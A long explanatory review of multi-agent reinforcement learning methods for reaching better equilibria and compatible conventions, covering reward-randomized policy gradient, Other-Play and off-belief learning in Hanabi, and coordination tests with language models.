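Here $\phi$ records which events happen to player *i* in one time step, and $w$ gives the points for each. Monster-Hunt, a stag hunt on a grid, has three such events: catching the monster together (5 points in the original game), eating an apple (2 points) and meeting the monster alone (−2 points).

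The designer then draws weight vectors, with each weight between $-C$ and $C$. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best, so in theory the choice of $C$ makes no difference. In practice, rewards on the wrong scale make training unstable.

Each weight vector gets its own pair of agents, trained from scratch. A single network that receives the weights as an extra input would take less computation, and Tang and colleagues tried one in the online game Agar.io, with new weights in every episode. Training was unstable, and the network behaved almost the same whatever weights it received. The researchers suspect that it learned mostly from the weights that made reward easy to earn.

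As in the single-move game, the designer then picks the pair that scores highest under the original rewards. All the equilibria in these experiments gave both players equal rewards, so one player's reward was enough to rank them. If equilibria favour different players, the designer must first decide how much weight to give each player's reward. Tang and colleagues mention this problem but don't test any such game.

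The last step is to train the best pair further in the original game. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and it reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. After the switch back to the original rewards, those predictions are wrong and could make a good policy worse. RPG therefore retrains the critic for a while with the policies frozen, then fine-tunes the policies.

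### Why an equilibrium of the altered game may not carry over

Because the reward is a weighted sum, a player's average total reward depends only on how often each event happens. Suppose one player switches policies while the partner does not, and let $\Delta$ be the resulting change in the average number of each event (discounted, if later rewards count for less). The original pair is an equilibrium under weights $w$ if $w\cdot\Delta\le 0$ for every switch. One of these switches may well have $w_0\cdot\Delta>0$ under the original weights $w_0$.

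Suppose two agents are trained in Monster-Hunt with weights [5, 0, 5], which make apples worthless. If one agent could give up one joint catch to eat three apples, $\Delta$ would be [−1, 3, 0]. It would lose 5 points in the altered game but gain 1 point in the original.

Tang and colleagues' ten-round stag hunt provides a more drastic example. In the original game, *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = −50 and *d* = 1. One altered game used payoffs of [0, 4, 4, 0], which reward players for choosing different actions. A pair trained on these payoffs had a combined score of −470 in the original game, the total when one player hunts the stag alone in all ten rounds. The lone hunter could gain 51 points per round by switching to the hare. A pair trained with [4, 0, 0, 0] scored about 75 out of a possible 80 and needed no fine-tuning.

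*ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward shaping, proves that changing the rewards in a deterministic game preserves the equilibria if each agent's new reward ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the old one. Random weights will usually change this order, as in the apple example.

The ranking is also not enough to determine equilibria in which players choose at random. In the single-move stag hunt, raising *c* from −10 to 0 keeps the ranking and the two main equilibria but moves the mixed one. By the basin formula above, the same change raises the chance of learning to hunt from 1.4% to 50%. A designer can therefore sometimes make the better equilibrium much easier to find without changing it.

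Fine-tuning corrects policies that are only slightly wrong for the original game. It doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, since small steps can miss a much better response that requires a very different policy. Tang and colleagues call their strategies approximate equilibria, but they don't report the obvious check of freezing one agent and training a new partner from scratch to see if it earns more than the one it replaced.

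### Monster-Hunt

Monster-Hunt takes place on a 5-by-5 grid with two agents, two apples and a monster that always moves towards the nearest agent. If both agents meet the monster at the same time, they catch it and each earns 5 points. The monster and the apples reappear at random places after each encounter, and an episode lasts 50 time steps. Tang and colleagues adapted this game and Escalation, described below, from Peysakhovich and Lerer.

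They compared RPG with six other methods:

- ordinary policy gradient
- policy gradient with shared rewards
- population training, which runs as many ordinary policies in parallel as RPG does and keeps the best
- a bonus for situations that the agent has rarely seen
- MAVEN, an exploration method for teams
- DIAYN, which first trains policies to behave differently from each other without using the game's reward

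RPG consistently reached a much higher reward than all six over three seeds. The comparison with DIAYN is slightly unfair. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the best DIAYN pair in the original game, as they did for RPG, but skipped the step of first retraining the critic, which they report makes learning much more stable.

The altered games produced two main ways of cooperating. In one, the agents go to a corner together and wait for the monster to come to them. In the other, which earns more, they meet first, then move towards the monster side by side. Since the monster is also moving towards them, they reach it sooner and can hunt more often.

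No weight vector reliably gave the best result, because the outcome also depended on the seed. With [5, 0, 2], the agents often learned to wait in the corner but sometimes learned the best strategy, which is to chase the monster. With [5, 0, 5], they cooperated well on every seed, so Tang and colleagues used those agents when [5, 0, 2] gave poor results. After fine-tuning, RPG found the best strategy every time.

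Both weight vectors make apples worthless and reward an agent for meeting the monster alone. They remove the temptation of the apples and the risk of facing the monster alone, which make the original game difficult, much like the random stag hunts in which hunting is better whatever the partner does. Under [5, 0, 5], agents probably stay together because the monster disappears after any encounter, so an agent that arrives late earns nothing.

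RPG also found a strong cooperative strategy with three agents, and earned much more than ordinary policy gradient and population training.

### Escalation

In Escalation, one cell of the grid is lit. When both agents step on it together, each earns 1 point and a neighbouring cell lights up. If only one agent steps on the lit cell, it loses 0.9*L*, where *L* is the number of steps they have taken together so far, and the game ends. The agents can stop following the lit cells at the same moment without a penalty.

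This gives the game an equilibrium for every value of *L*. If the partner leaves after *L* steps, staying longer brings a penalty of 0.9*L* and leaving earlier earns fewer points, so the best response is to leave at the same time. The best equilibrium for both players is never to leave.

The rising penalty makes that equilibrium hard to learn with an unreliable partner. If the partner misses the lit cell one time in ten, the next step earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9*L* with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is positive only while *L* is below 10 (own calculation). If the partner misses half the time, as may happen early in training, the expected reward is barely positive for a second joint step and negative for a third.

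The original weights are 1 for a joint step and, when an agent is left alone, −0.9 for each earlier step. Different weights led to different numbers of joint steps, and so to different equilibria. With [1, 0], which removes the penalty, the agents learned the best strategy and needed no fine-tuning.

In this game, a designer who understood the problem could have guessed the right weights without random sampling. The designer had already solved much of the problem by making the penalty a separate feature.

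### Agar.io

Agar.io is an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Larger cells move more slowly, and a player can split a cell in two to lunge at a target. In Tang and colleagues' version, two learning agents hunt five smaller, scripted cells. These cells are fast and hard for one agent to catch, but the two agents can surround them. Hunting together is risky for the smaller agent because the larger one can eat it.

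Agents earn reward for gaining mass. They lose reward for losing mass in the standard setting but not in the aggressive one. Tang and colleagues varied two weights between 0 and 1, one for the reward for eating the other agent and one for how far the agents share their rewards. The original game has weights [1, 0], meaning full reward for eating the other agent and no sharing.

The table gives the average reward per episode and the number of times an agent caught a scripted cell while the other agent was close by. Standard deviations over three seeds are in brackets. Random network distillation is an exploration method that rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations.

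| Method | Standard: reward | Standard: joint catches | Aggressive: reward | Aggressive: joint catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1.1 (0.8) | 0.5 | 3.6 (0.1) | 0.0 |
| Random network distillation | 2.8 (0.3) | 1.3 | 3.2 (0.2) | 0.0 |
| Population training | 3.8 (0.3) | 1.9 | 3.3 (0.2) | 0.0 |
| Best altered-reward pair, before fine-tuning | 3.8 (0.2) | 2.2 | 6.0 (0.5) | 1.6 |
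| RPG | 4.3 (0.2) | 2.0 | 8.9 (0.3) | 2.0 |

In the standard setting, most of the improvement comes from running several policies and keeping the best. Population training, which does this without changing the rewards, raises the score from 1.1 to 3.8. RPG adds another 0.5, but only after fine-tuning, and with three seeds that difference could be due to chance.

Population training is also the fairest comparison. Tang and colleagues trained with altered rewards for 40 million steps and then trained the best pair for another 20 million, while the single-run methods trained for 60 million. But every training run began with 15 million steps on an easier version of the game, so the 40 million probably applies to each of the four weight vectors. If so, RPG used about 180 million steps in total.

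The aggressive setting gives much stronger evidence for altering the rewards, because none of the other methods produced any cooperation. Sharing rewards equally, with weights [1, 1], wasn't enough either. The agents learned a strategy that Tang and colleagues call *Sacrifice*, where the smaller agent rarely hunts and waits in a corner for the larger one to eat it. This strategy scored 4.6 in the original game, with almost no joint catches.

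*Sacrifice* works because agents in the aggressive setting can be rewarded for the same mass more than once. If one agent gains 10 units by hunting and its partner then eats those 10 units, the pair earns 20 points, since the agent that lost the mass receives no penalty. With [0.5, 1], the agents sometimes learned to do this repeatedly. In this *Perpetual* strategy, one agent splits and lets the other eat some of its pieces, and later they swap roles.

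The most successful pair came from [0, 0], which gives no reward for eating the partner and involves no sharing. These agents learned to hunt together. When fine-tuning restored the reward for eating the partner, they also began to feed each other, nearly doubling how often one ate part of the other. The score of 8.9 reflects both better hunting and exploiting a loophole in the reward. Still, these agents caught far more scripted cells than any baseline.

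The search was also less random than the method's name suggests. In Agar.io, Tang and colleagues tried only four or five weight vectors per setting, with every weight set to 0, 0.5 or 1. Theorem 2 gives the odds of success in the simple stag hunt, but nothing guarantees that trying these vectors will uncover all the equilibria in Agar.io, or even the best one.

### An agent that adapts to its partner

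The discarded pairs can still be useful as training partners. Tang and colleagues train a new agent against a set of them, drawing a different partner for each episode. The agent has a memory and must infer its partner's type from the partner's behaviour. Only the critic, which the agent doesn't use after training, receives the partner's identity. The method can't work in a single-move game, because the agent can't observe its partner's behaviour before acting.

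Many of the trained pairs behave alike, so the set needs only one policy for each kind of behaviour. RPG cannot recognise duplicates automatically, so a person has to sort the pairs.

In Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues trained the adaptive agent with four partners and tested it with four others. The test partners had learned under different weights but covered the same four types of behaviour as the training partners. The table shows the average number of events per episode, with standard deviations in brackets.

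| Test partner | Monster caught together | Monster met alone | Apples eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes for the monster | 16.3 (19.2) | 1.2 (0.4) | 12.4 (7.3) |
| Tries to catch the monster jointly | 20.9 (0.8) | 0.4 (0.1) | 3.3 (0.8) |
| Goes for the monster but avoids the other agent | 14.2 (18.0) | 2.2 (1.2) | 10.9 (7.0) |
| Only eats apples | 2.7 (1.0) | 2.2 (1.4) | 13.6 (3.8) |

The agent clearly distinguishes a cooperative hunter from an apple eater. Its results with the other two partners vary widely between runs. With one of them, it averaged 16.3 joint catches over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 19.2. Because a count can't be negative, this implies that at least one run averaged about five joint catches or fewer (own calculation). The same is true for the partner that avoids the other agent. Tang and colleagues say that the agent successfully exploits all four partners,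 which overstates its results with these two.

The results in the ten-round stag hunt are even less encouraging. The adaptive agent hunted the stag in 9.3 of the ten rounds on average when paired with a program that always did so, but it still hunted in 3.6 rounds (standard deviation 4.3) when paired with one that always took the hare. If a lone hunter loses 50 points, as in the original version of this game, the agent would score about −174 points per episode with the second program, while taking the hare every round would have earned 10.

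In Agar.io, Tang and colleagues used the standard setting and replaced the partner halfway through each episode. They compared the agent's reward in the second half with the rewards of two specialists, one suited to cooperative partners and one to competitive partners.

When a competitive partner replaced a cooperative one, the adaptive agent earned 0.7, close to the right specialist's 0.8 and better than the wrong specialist's −0.2. When a cooperative partner replaced a competitive one, it earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the right specialist and 1.1 for the wrong one. The agent adapted well when its partner became competitive, but made only a little over half the possible gain when its partner became cooperative. The standard deviations are between 0.5 and 1.2, so these figures are imprecise.

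### Changing rewards within a single training run

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, also randomizes rewards but changes them in every episode of a single training run. The agents share their rewards to varying degrees. During training, agent *i* receives

$$\tilde R_i = \sum_j T_{ij} R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is agent *j*'s reward in the original game and $T_{ij}$ is the weight that agent *i* gives it. Each agent's weights add up to 1. At the start of an episode, the training program divides the agents into random groups and draws new weights within each group. The agents receive only noisy readings of these weights, along with how noisy the readings are. After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game, where each cares only about its own reward and has no doubt about this.

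The noise makes agents pay attention to one another, because an agent that can't tell whether its partner shares its interests has to judge from what the partner does. In RPG, by contrast, the rewards stay fixed throughout a pair's training, and an agent learns to adapt only in a separate second stage.

Baker tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Ordinary selfish agents learned to always defect. Agents with random preferences learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more often against a program that always defected. This pattern held across ten runs.

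When both agents received the same noisy readings, they ended up defecting. When they received different readings with the same noise level, they cooperated, but often did so even with a program that always defected. Agents learned to reciprocate most reliably when the noise levels also differed, though they still needed to play some training games against earlier versions of themselves.

Baker's method also worked in Prisoner's Buddy, which is a stag hunt when there are only two players. Each agent picks a partner or sits out. Two agents that pick each other earn 2 points each. If the choice isn't mutual, the agent that made it loses 2 points and the one it picked gains 1. In a group of five, selfish agents never formed pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that usually lasted the whole episode.

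Baker writes that the method is no "silver bullet", and its results were weaker in Oasis, a simulated physical world in which three agents compete for enough food to keep two alive. Two agents often learned to team up and keep the third away from the food, and the third suffered up to 90% of the deaths. They still did worse than agents trained in fixed teams. Training also required about 3.8 million episodes for 1,000 iterations.

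Baker's success with a single policy is compatible with the failure of Tang and colleagues' single network in Agar.io, because their goals differed. Tang and colleagues needed distinct behaviour for each weight vector, whereas Baker needed good play only under the original selfish preferences. Random preferences can help an agent find a better equilibrium without producing a collection of different strategies.

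### Searching for new strategies without changing the game

RPG depends on someone choosing the right features, which later methods try to avoid. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduces RSPO, which trains policies one after another and pushes each to differ from those before it. If an episode would have been unlikely under all the earlier policies, the new policy learns from the game's reward as usual. Otherwise it ignores that reward and receives one for behaving differently. In 20 rounds of Monster-Hunt, RSPO found the apple-eating strategy, the chase, and waiting in a corner or at an edge. RPG found all of these except waiting at an edge, perhaps because none of its three features includes position. In Escalation, RPG was the only one of the earlier methods tested to find any cooperative equilibrium,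 while RSPO's second policy learned to cooperate throughout. These results support Tang and colleagues' main findings but aren't an independent replication, since Yi Wu is an author of both papers. The Monster-Hunt rules may also differ, because Zhou and colleagues give the value of an apple as 2 in one place and 1 in another.

*Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2022) reuses the same games to study agents with different attitudes to risk, and raises the penalty for meeting the monster alone from 2 to 10.

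Methods that search for novel strategies need a measure of novelty, which can be misleading. In a combat task from the video game *StarCraft II*, Zhou and colleagues found that four policies that looked identical to a human observer scored 0.981 out of 1 on a standard measure of diversity. Attacking and then moving looks much the same as moving and then attacking, but the measure counts them as different because the actions differ at each step. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) instead compares the situations that policies reach, and it accepts strategies that earn less as long as they are different. For complex games, Zhou and colleagues still consider watching the agents play the best way to tell their strategies apart.

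## Conventions in Hanabi: equally good equilibria that fail together

Once reward randomization has produced both stag-hunting and hare-hunting pairs in a stag hunt, choosing between them is easy because the stag hunters score higher. In Hanabi, many equilibria have exactly the same score, so the hard part is finding one that a stranger will also play.

Let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be a team's average score. Suppose one training run produces the pair $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and another produces $(\rho_1,\rho_2)$. The two runs have learned different but equally good conventions if

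$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=J(\rho_1,\rho_2), \quad \text{while } J(\pi_1,\rho_2) \text{ and } J(\rho_1,\pi_2) \text{ are lower.}$$

In Stag Hunt, a stag hunter and a hare hunter also make a bad team, but their equilibria have different scores. The Hanabi conventions have equal scores in self-play, so those scores can't show that players using different conventions play badly together.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without communicating. They earn 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. The levers have no labels that both players know, so the players can only pick at random and earn 0.1 on average.

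Now suppose one lever gives a reward of only 0.9. If both players choose at random among the other nine, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both pull the worse lever, they earn 0.9.

| What the agent learns to pull | With its training partner | With a stranger trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine levers that pay 1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| The lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

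Self-play leads to the first row because 1.0 is the highest score a pair can reach. People often solve coordination problems by looking for an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes focal points as the reason people can coordinate when many choices are formally equivalent. In the lever game, only the lever with the lower payoff stands out.

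Reward randomization could easily produce a pair that pulls the 0.9 lever, for instance by raising its reward to 1.1 during training. The pair would keep pulling it under the original rewards, since a player who switches alone earns nothing. But Tang and colleagues keep the pair that scores highest in the original game, so they would discard this one for a pair that scores 1.0. Training an agent against a population of self-play agents also fails, because the agent would learn to pick at random among the nine better levers, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

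### How Other-Play works

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, is self-play with scrambled labels. The designer first lists the game's symmetries. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of the situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged:

$$P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))=P(s'\mid s,a), \qquad R(\phi(s),\phi(a))=R(s,a),$$

with a matching condition for what each player observes. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. The ranks aren't interchangeable, because every stack runs from 1 to 5.

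At the start of each training game, the program draws a random symmetry for each player and relabels everything that player sees and does. One agent's blue may be its partner's red, and neither agent knows this. The agents then learn from their score as usual. The objective is therefore

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\bigr].$$

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a convention in which a player hints "blue" to make the partner play the first card from the left. With scrambled colours, the partner sees this hint as blue in only one game out of five, so the signal mostly fails and the agents have no reason to learn it. They can still use ranks, card positions and the literal content of a hint, none of which depend on the names of the colours.

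In the lever game, scrambling lowers the training score of a pair that always pulls the same 1.0 lever to 0.11, so the 0.9 lever becomes the best choice, but small gradient steps may not find it. If the partner pulls all ten levers equally often, the 0.9 lever earns 0.09 on average and each of the others earns 0.10, so learning moves away from the 0.9 lever. It moves toward that lever only if the partner already pulls it more than about 11% of the time (own calculation). Hu and colleagues' agents did learn to pull it, so their starting policies or learning rule presumably avoided this problem.

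Hu and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the symmetries. Finding them automatically is, in general, as hard as testing whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, and no fast method for that is known. They also claim that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than use it too, and that no other learning method would score higher if both used it. Their proof assumes that Other-Play has only one best solution.

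### Hanabi results from 2020

Hu and colleagues started their main experiment with the agents that scored 23.97 together and 2.52 with others, and added Other-Play, a prediction task, or both. The prediction task trains an agent to judge whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
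| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowers the self-play score, so agents seem able to do almost as well without colour-based codes. But the prediction task alone helps slightly more than Other-Play alone, even though it doesn't address symmetries. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

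With Other-Play alone, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complex networks developed different strategies. One strategy used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so scrambling them can't disrupt it.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an agent trained with both additions and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Other-Play, because the researchers downloaded the self-play agent from earlier work instead of training a matching one. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, which happened in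 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the published rules, those games would have scored zero, so the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75 (own calculation).

### When Other-Play has several solutions

Treutlein and colleagues show that Other-Play can have several best solutions that don't work together. Their example is a two-round game with two levers. In each round, the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled.

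Without shared labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again in the second round either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. The table gives the average total over both rounds (own calculation).

| | Partner repeats after a match | Partner switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
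| Repeat after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Switch after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |

This has the same structure as two people choosing sides in a corridor. Other-Play can't solve the problem, because swapping the names of the levers doesn't turn "repeat" into "switch". In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, separate runs learned both conventions equally well. If each agent is equally likely to learn either convention, two agents trained separately score 0 on average instead of 0.5.

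The fifth-card convention is the same kind of case, since relabelling doesn't turn "any colour hint means play your fifth card" into "any colour hint means play your first". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain why plain Other-Play scores over eight points less in Hanabi cross-play than in self-play. The ties probably explain some of the gap, but the large benefit from the prediction task suggests that they don't explain all of it.

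Treutlein and colleagues then add a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains up to 32 policies with Other-Play. A neural network with fixed random weights assigns a number to every possible course of play, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average number across its games. Designers who use the same network tend to choose compatible policies. In the experiments, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum. They also prove that Other-Play with an ideal tie-breaking rule is the best possible method when designers can share a learning method but not labels.

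Yet Treutlein and colleagues regard this result as an argument against the formal problem. The shared network is an arbitrary agreement made in advance, which is what zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. A less arbitrary rule might favour simpler policies, which would select "repeat", but such a rule isn't always available. In another of their games, the players have slightly different jobs. Every best solution under Other-Play has one particular player change levers after a mismatch, but the game gives no basis for choosing which player. They would prefer both players to choose at random, but Other-Play never learns this because choosing at random scores lower.

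They propose letting designers agree on high-level ideas but not on random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Later progress in Hanabi

A more direct remedy is to stop agents from reading conventions into each other's actions. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train an agent to interpret every past action as if a random player had chosen it, while expecting sensible play from then on. A random player's hint about green has no hidden meaning, so the agent learns only which cards are green. It can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act on their literal content.

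For a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, this procedure has exactly one solution, so in principle independent runs agree and the designer doesn't need a list of symmetries. The resulting agents score 20.92 when paired with themselves. The best self-play agents score about 24, so conventions seem to add only about three points in Hanabi.

The procedure can also build conventions in a controlled way. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had chosen them, a level-3 agent interprets them as if a level-2 agent had, and so on. If a level-2 agent sees its partner avoid a move that looks good, it can infer that the partner knows something it doesn't.

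*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses another hierarchy. The lowest level plays randomly, and each level above it learns a best response to the level below. Earlier researchers trained the levels one after another, with poor results. Cui and colleagues train all the levels at once, so each learns with a partner that keeps changing and can't rely on that partner's quirks. This raises the fifth level's cross-play score from 17.17 to 22.14. They then train a final agent as a best response to the whole hierarchy.

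They test these methods with three more partners. Color Bot relies on colour hints, Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent, relies on rank hints, and Clone Bot is a network trained to copy human moves from about 209,000 online games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | not reported | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 | 16.00 |
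| Best response to the hierarchy | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

The two later methods have almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play, but they score about seven or more points lower with Clone Bot. Other-Play's 8.55 is well below the 15.75 it scored with people, partly because Cui and colleagues give a team zero points when it loses its last life. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods now score above 24 and experienced human players above 20. However, *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier Hanabi studies that a high score among artificial agents does not guarantee good play with people.

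### What a reward bonus can and can't select

Color Bot is a Hanabi agent trained with an altered reward. Cui and colleagues found that Other-Play agents tend to hint at a playable card's rank, and the partner often plays that card without knowing its colour. They wanted an agent that did the same with colours but found it hard to get one by ordinary training. So they gave the agent an extra reward of 0.25 for each colour hint and trained it until it stopped improving. After they removed the bonus and trained it for another 24 hours, it still relied mainly on colour hints.

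This is close to reward-randomized policy gradient with a single, hand-picked reward. The bonus can change which class of conventions the agent learns because no symmetry of Hanabi turns a colour hint into a rank hint. Let $N(\pi)$ be the average number of colour hints per game when the team follows $\pi$. The altered score is

$$J_b(\pi)=J(\pi)+0.25\,N(\pi).$$

Suppose a colour-based team gives 12 more colour hints per game than a rank-based team. The bonus then gives it a three-point advantage, so it looks better as long as it trails by less than three points in the original game.

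But the bonus can't choose between two conventions that are relabellings of each other (own argument). Swapping blue and red changes the colour that a player names but not the number of colour hints, so $N(\phi(\pi))=N(\pi)$. The original score doesn't change either, so

$$J_b(\phi(\pi))=J_b(\pi)$$

for every rearrangement of the colours, however large the bonus. If a code gives each of the five colours a different meaning, it has 120 equally good versions. Two independent runs that are equally likely to learn any of them will choose the same one only once in 120 attempts.

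A convention that treats all colours alike, such as "if I name a card's colour, play that card", avoids this problem because relabelling the colours leaves it unchanged. The bonus makes colour hints more likely but doesn't favour this convention over an arbitrary code. Cui and colleagues found that their results varied between runs, and that training became more stable when they removed the partner's last action from the agent's observations. They describe that input as a shortcut to arbitrary conventions. This fits the argument, though they don't report whether the runs differed by a relabelling of colours.

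A bonus can select a single version if it breaks the symmetry. The designer would have to reward a particular use of a hint, such as a blue hint followed by playing the leftmost card. If the bonus rewarded only blue hints, the other four colours would remain interchangeable and a blue hint could still mean anything. For their agents to match, two designers would need the same bonus and the same name for each colour, which amounts to agreeing on the convention in advance, as with Treutlein and colleagues' shared network. If each designer drew such bonuses independently at random, their agents would be no more likely to match than before.

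### Language models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they might tend to choose the same conventions. Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small games. Some of their agents read a description of the game and chose one action at a time, while others wrote a program to play both roles. The researchers told the agents in the prompts that they would be scored with independently developed partners.

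In the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob can guess which it is. Alice can leave a light off or switch it on without losing points, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and earn 1 point for the team. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess earns 0.5. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both earn 10 if the players agree, while removing the wall lets them score 5 without a convention. If Bob guesses, using the light has a higher expected score than removing the wall only when the players are more than 75% likely to share a convention (own calculation).

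Hayler and colleagues had each of five models write six programs. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
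| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Arbitrary conventions are therefore still a problem for agents with similar training data, and often even for identical models. The middle column comes from only three pairings per model, so the figures for individual models are rough. Still, two of the five models coordinated almost perfectly with copies of themselves, while none did well with the other models.

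The agents' explanations show why. When the models chose one action at a time, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each described their convention as the usual or natural one, but Gemini used the light to mean "cat" and GPT took it to mean "dog". Some programs matched the options by their order in a list, while others treated the light as a binary digit, so "off" was 0 and meant "cat". Alphabetical order is also unreliable, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* (cat) comes after *Hund* (dog) in German.

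GPT-5.2 did worse when the prompt described its partner as an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%. Otherwise it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner couldn't use the light to identify the animal.

Newer models aren't consistently better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it in 74% of trials. But GPT-5.6 Sol did so in at most 11%, far less often than GPT-5.2.

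Shared training data can help programs written by different models coordinate when one convention stands out. In one version of the game Tiny Hanabi, two signalling schemes earn 10 and a safe choice earns 8. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 together because most of them matched letters to numbers in order. In the original version, the only scheme that always earns 10 uses the reverse order. Some programs chose it and others kept to the usual order, so the average between models fell to 6.48.

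Language models also did well in a game where the difficulty is finding a better equilibrium. Bob controls a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline. Alice, standing above, can see which it is and decides whether to jump. Bob sees only whether she jumps, then decides whether to pull the lever. If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls the lever, they are in equilibrium, and standard multi-agent learning methods usually stop there. Several language models worked out that Alice should jump only when there is a trampoline, so Bob knows he can safely pull the lever if she jumps. They could reason about both players changing at once, but that isn't enough to choose between two equally good signals.

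Hayler and colleagues use a remedy that resembles Other-Play, giving every agent the same short instruction to avoid any signal that an equivalent one could replace. In Cat & Dog, the average score between different models' programs rose from −0.51 to 4.46. Four models that chose one action at a time scored 5 in every pairing.

The instruction can also make agents too cautious. In a similar game with ten rounds, agents can give up points to reveal the answer in early rounds and so establish a signal for later ones. Without the instruction, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 when paired with itself. With the instruction, the agents revealed the answer every time and scored 50.

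## Searching for incompatible conventions without rewarding sabotage

Bad cross-play helps identify new conventions, although it is a problem for agents that have to play with strangers. If two pairs of agents each score well together but badly after swapping partners, they have probably learned different conventions. A training program can reward a new pair for succeeding together and penalize it for succeeding with the agents already trained. But an agent can also avoid the penalty by recognising a stranger and refusing to cooperate.

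### The cross-play objective

Cross-play measures only differences that matter to the partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two pairs of Overcooked cooks who divide the work the same way but walk different routes. The cooks could swap partners without losing any points.

Let $\pi_B$ be a pair that the program has already trained and $\pi_A$ a new one. In *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) train the new pair to maximize

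$$J(\pi_A,\pi_A)-\lambda J(\pi_A,\pi_B).$$

The first term is the new pair's self-play score, the second is its cross-play score with the old pair, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If there are several other pairs, the penalty uses the new pair's highest cross-play score with any of them.

A small matrix game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

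| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the first pair has learned (B, E). The next table gives scores (own calculation) for three candidates for the second pair, with cross-play averaged over the two ways of mixing the pairs. The other three combinations get zero or less in self-play and never score highest.

| Second pair | Self-play | Cross-play with (B, E) | Objective at λ = 0.1 | Objective at λ = 0.5 |
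|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B, E) again | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| (A, C) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (A, D) | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

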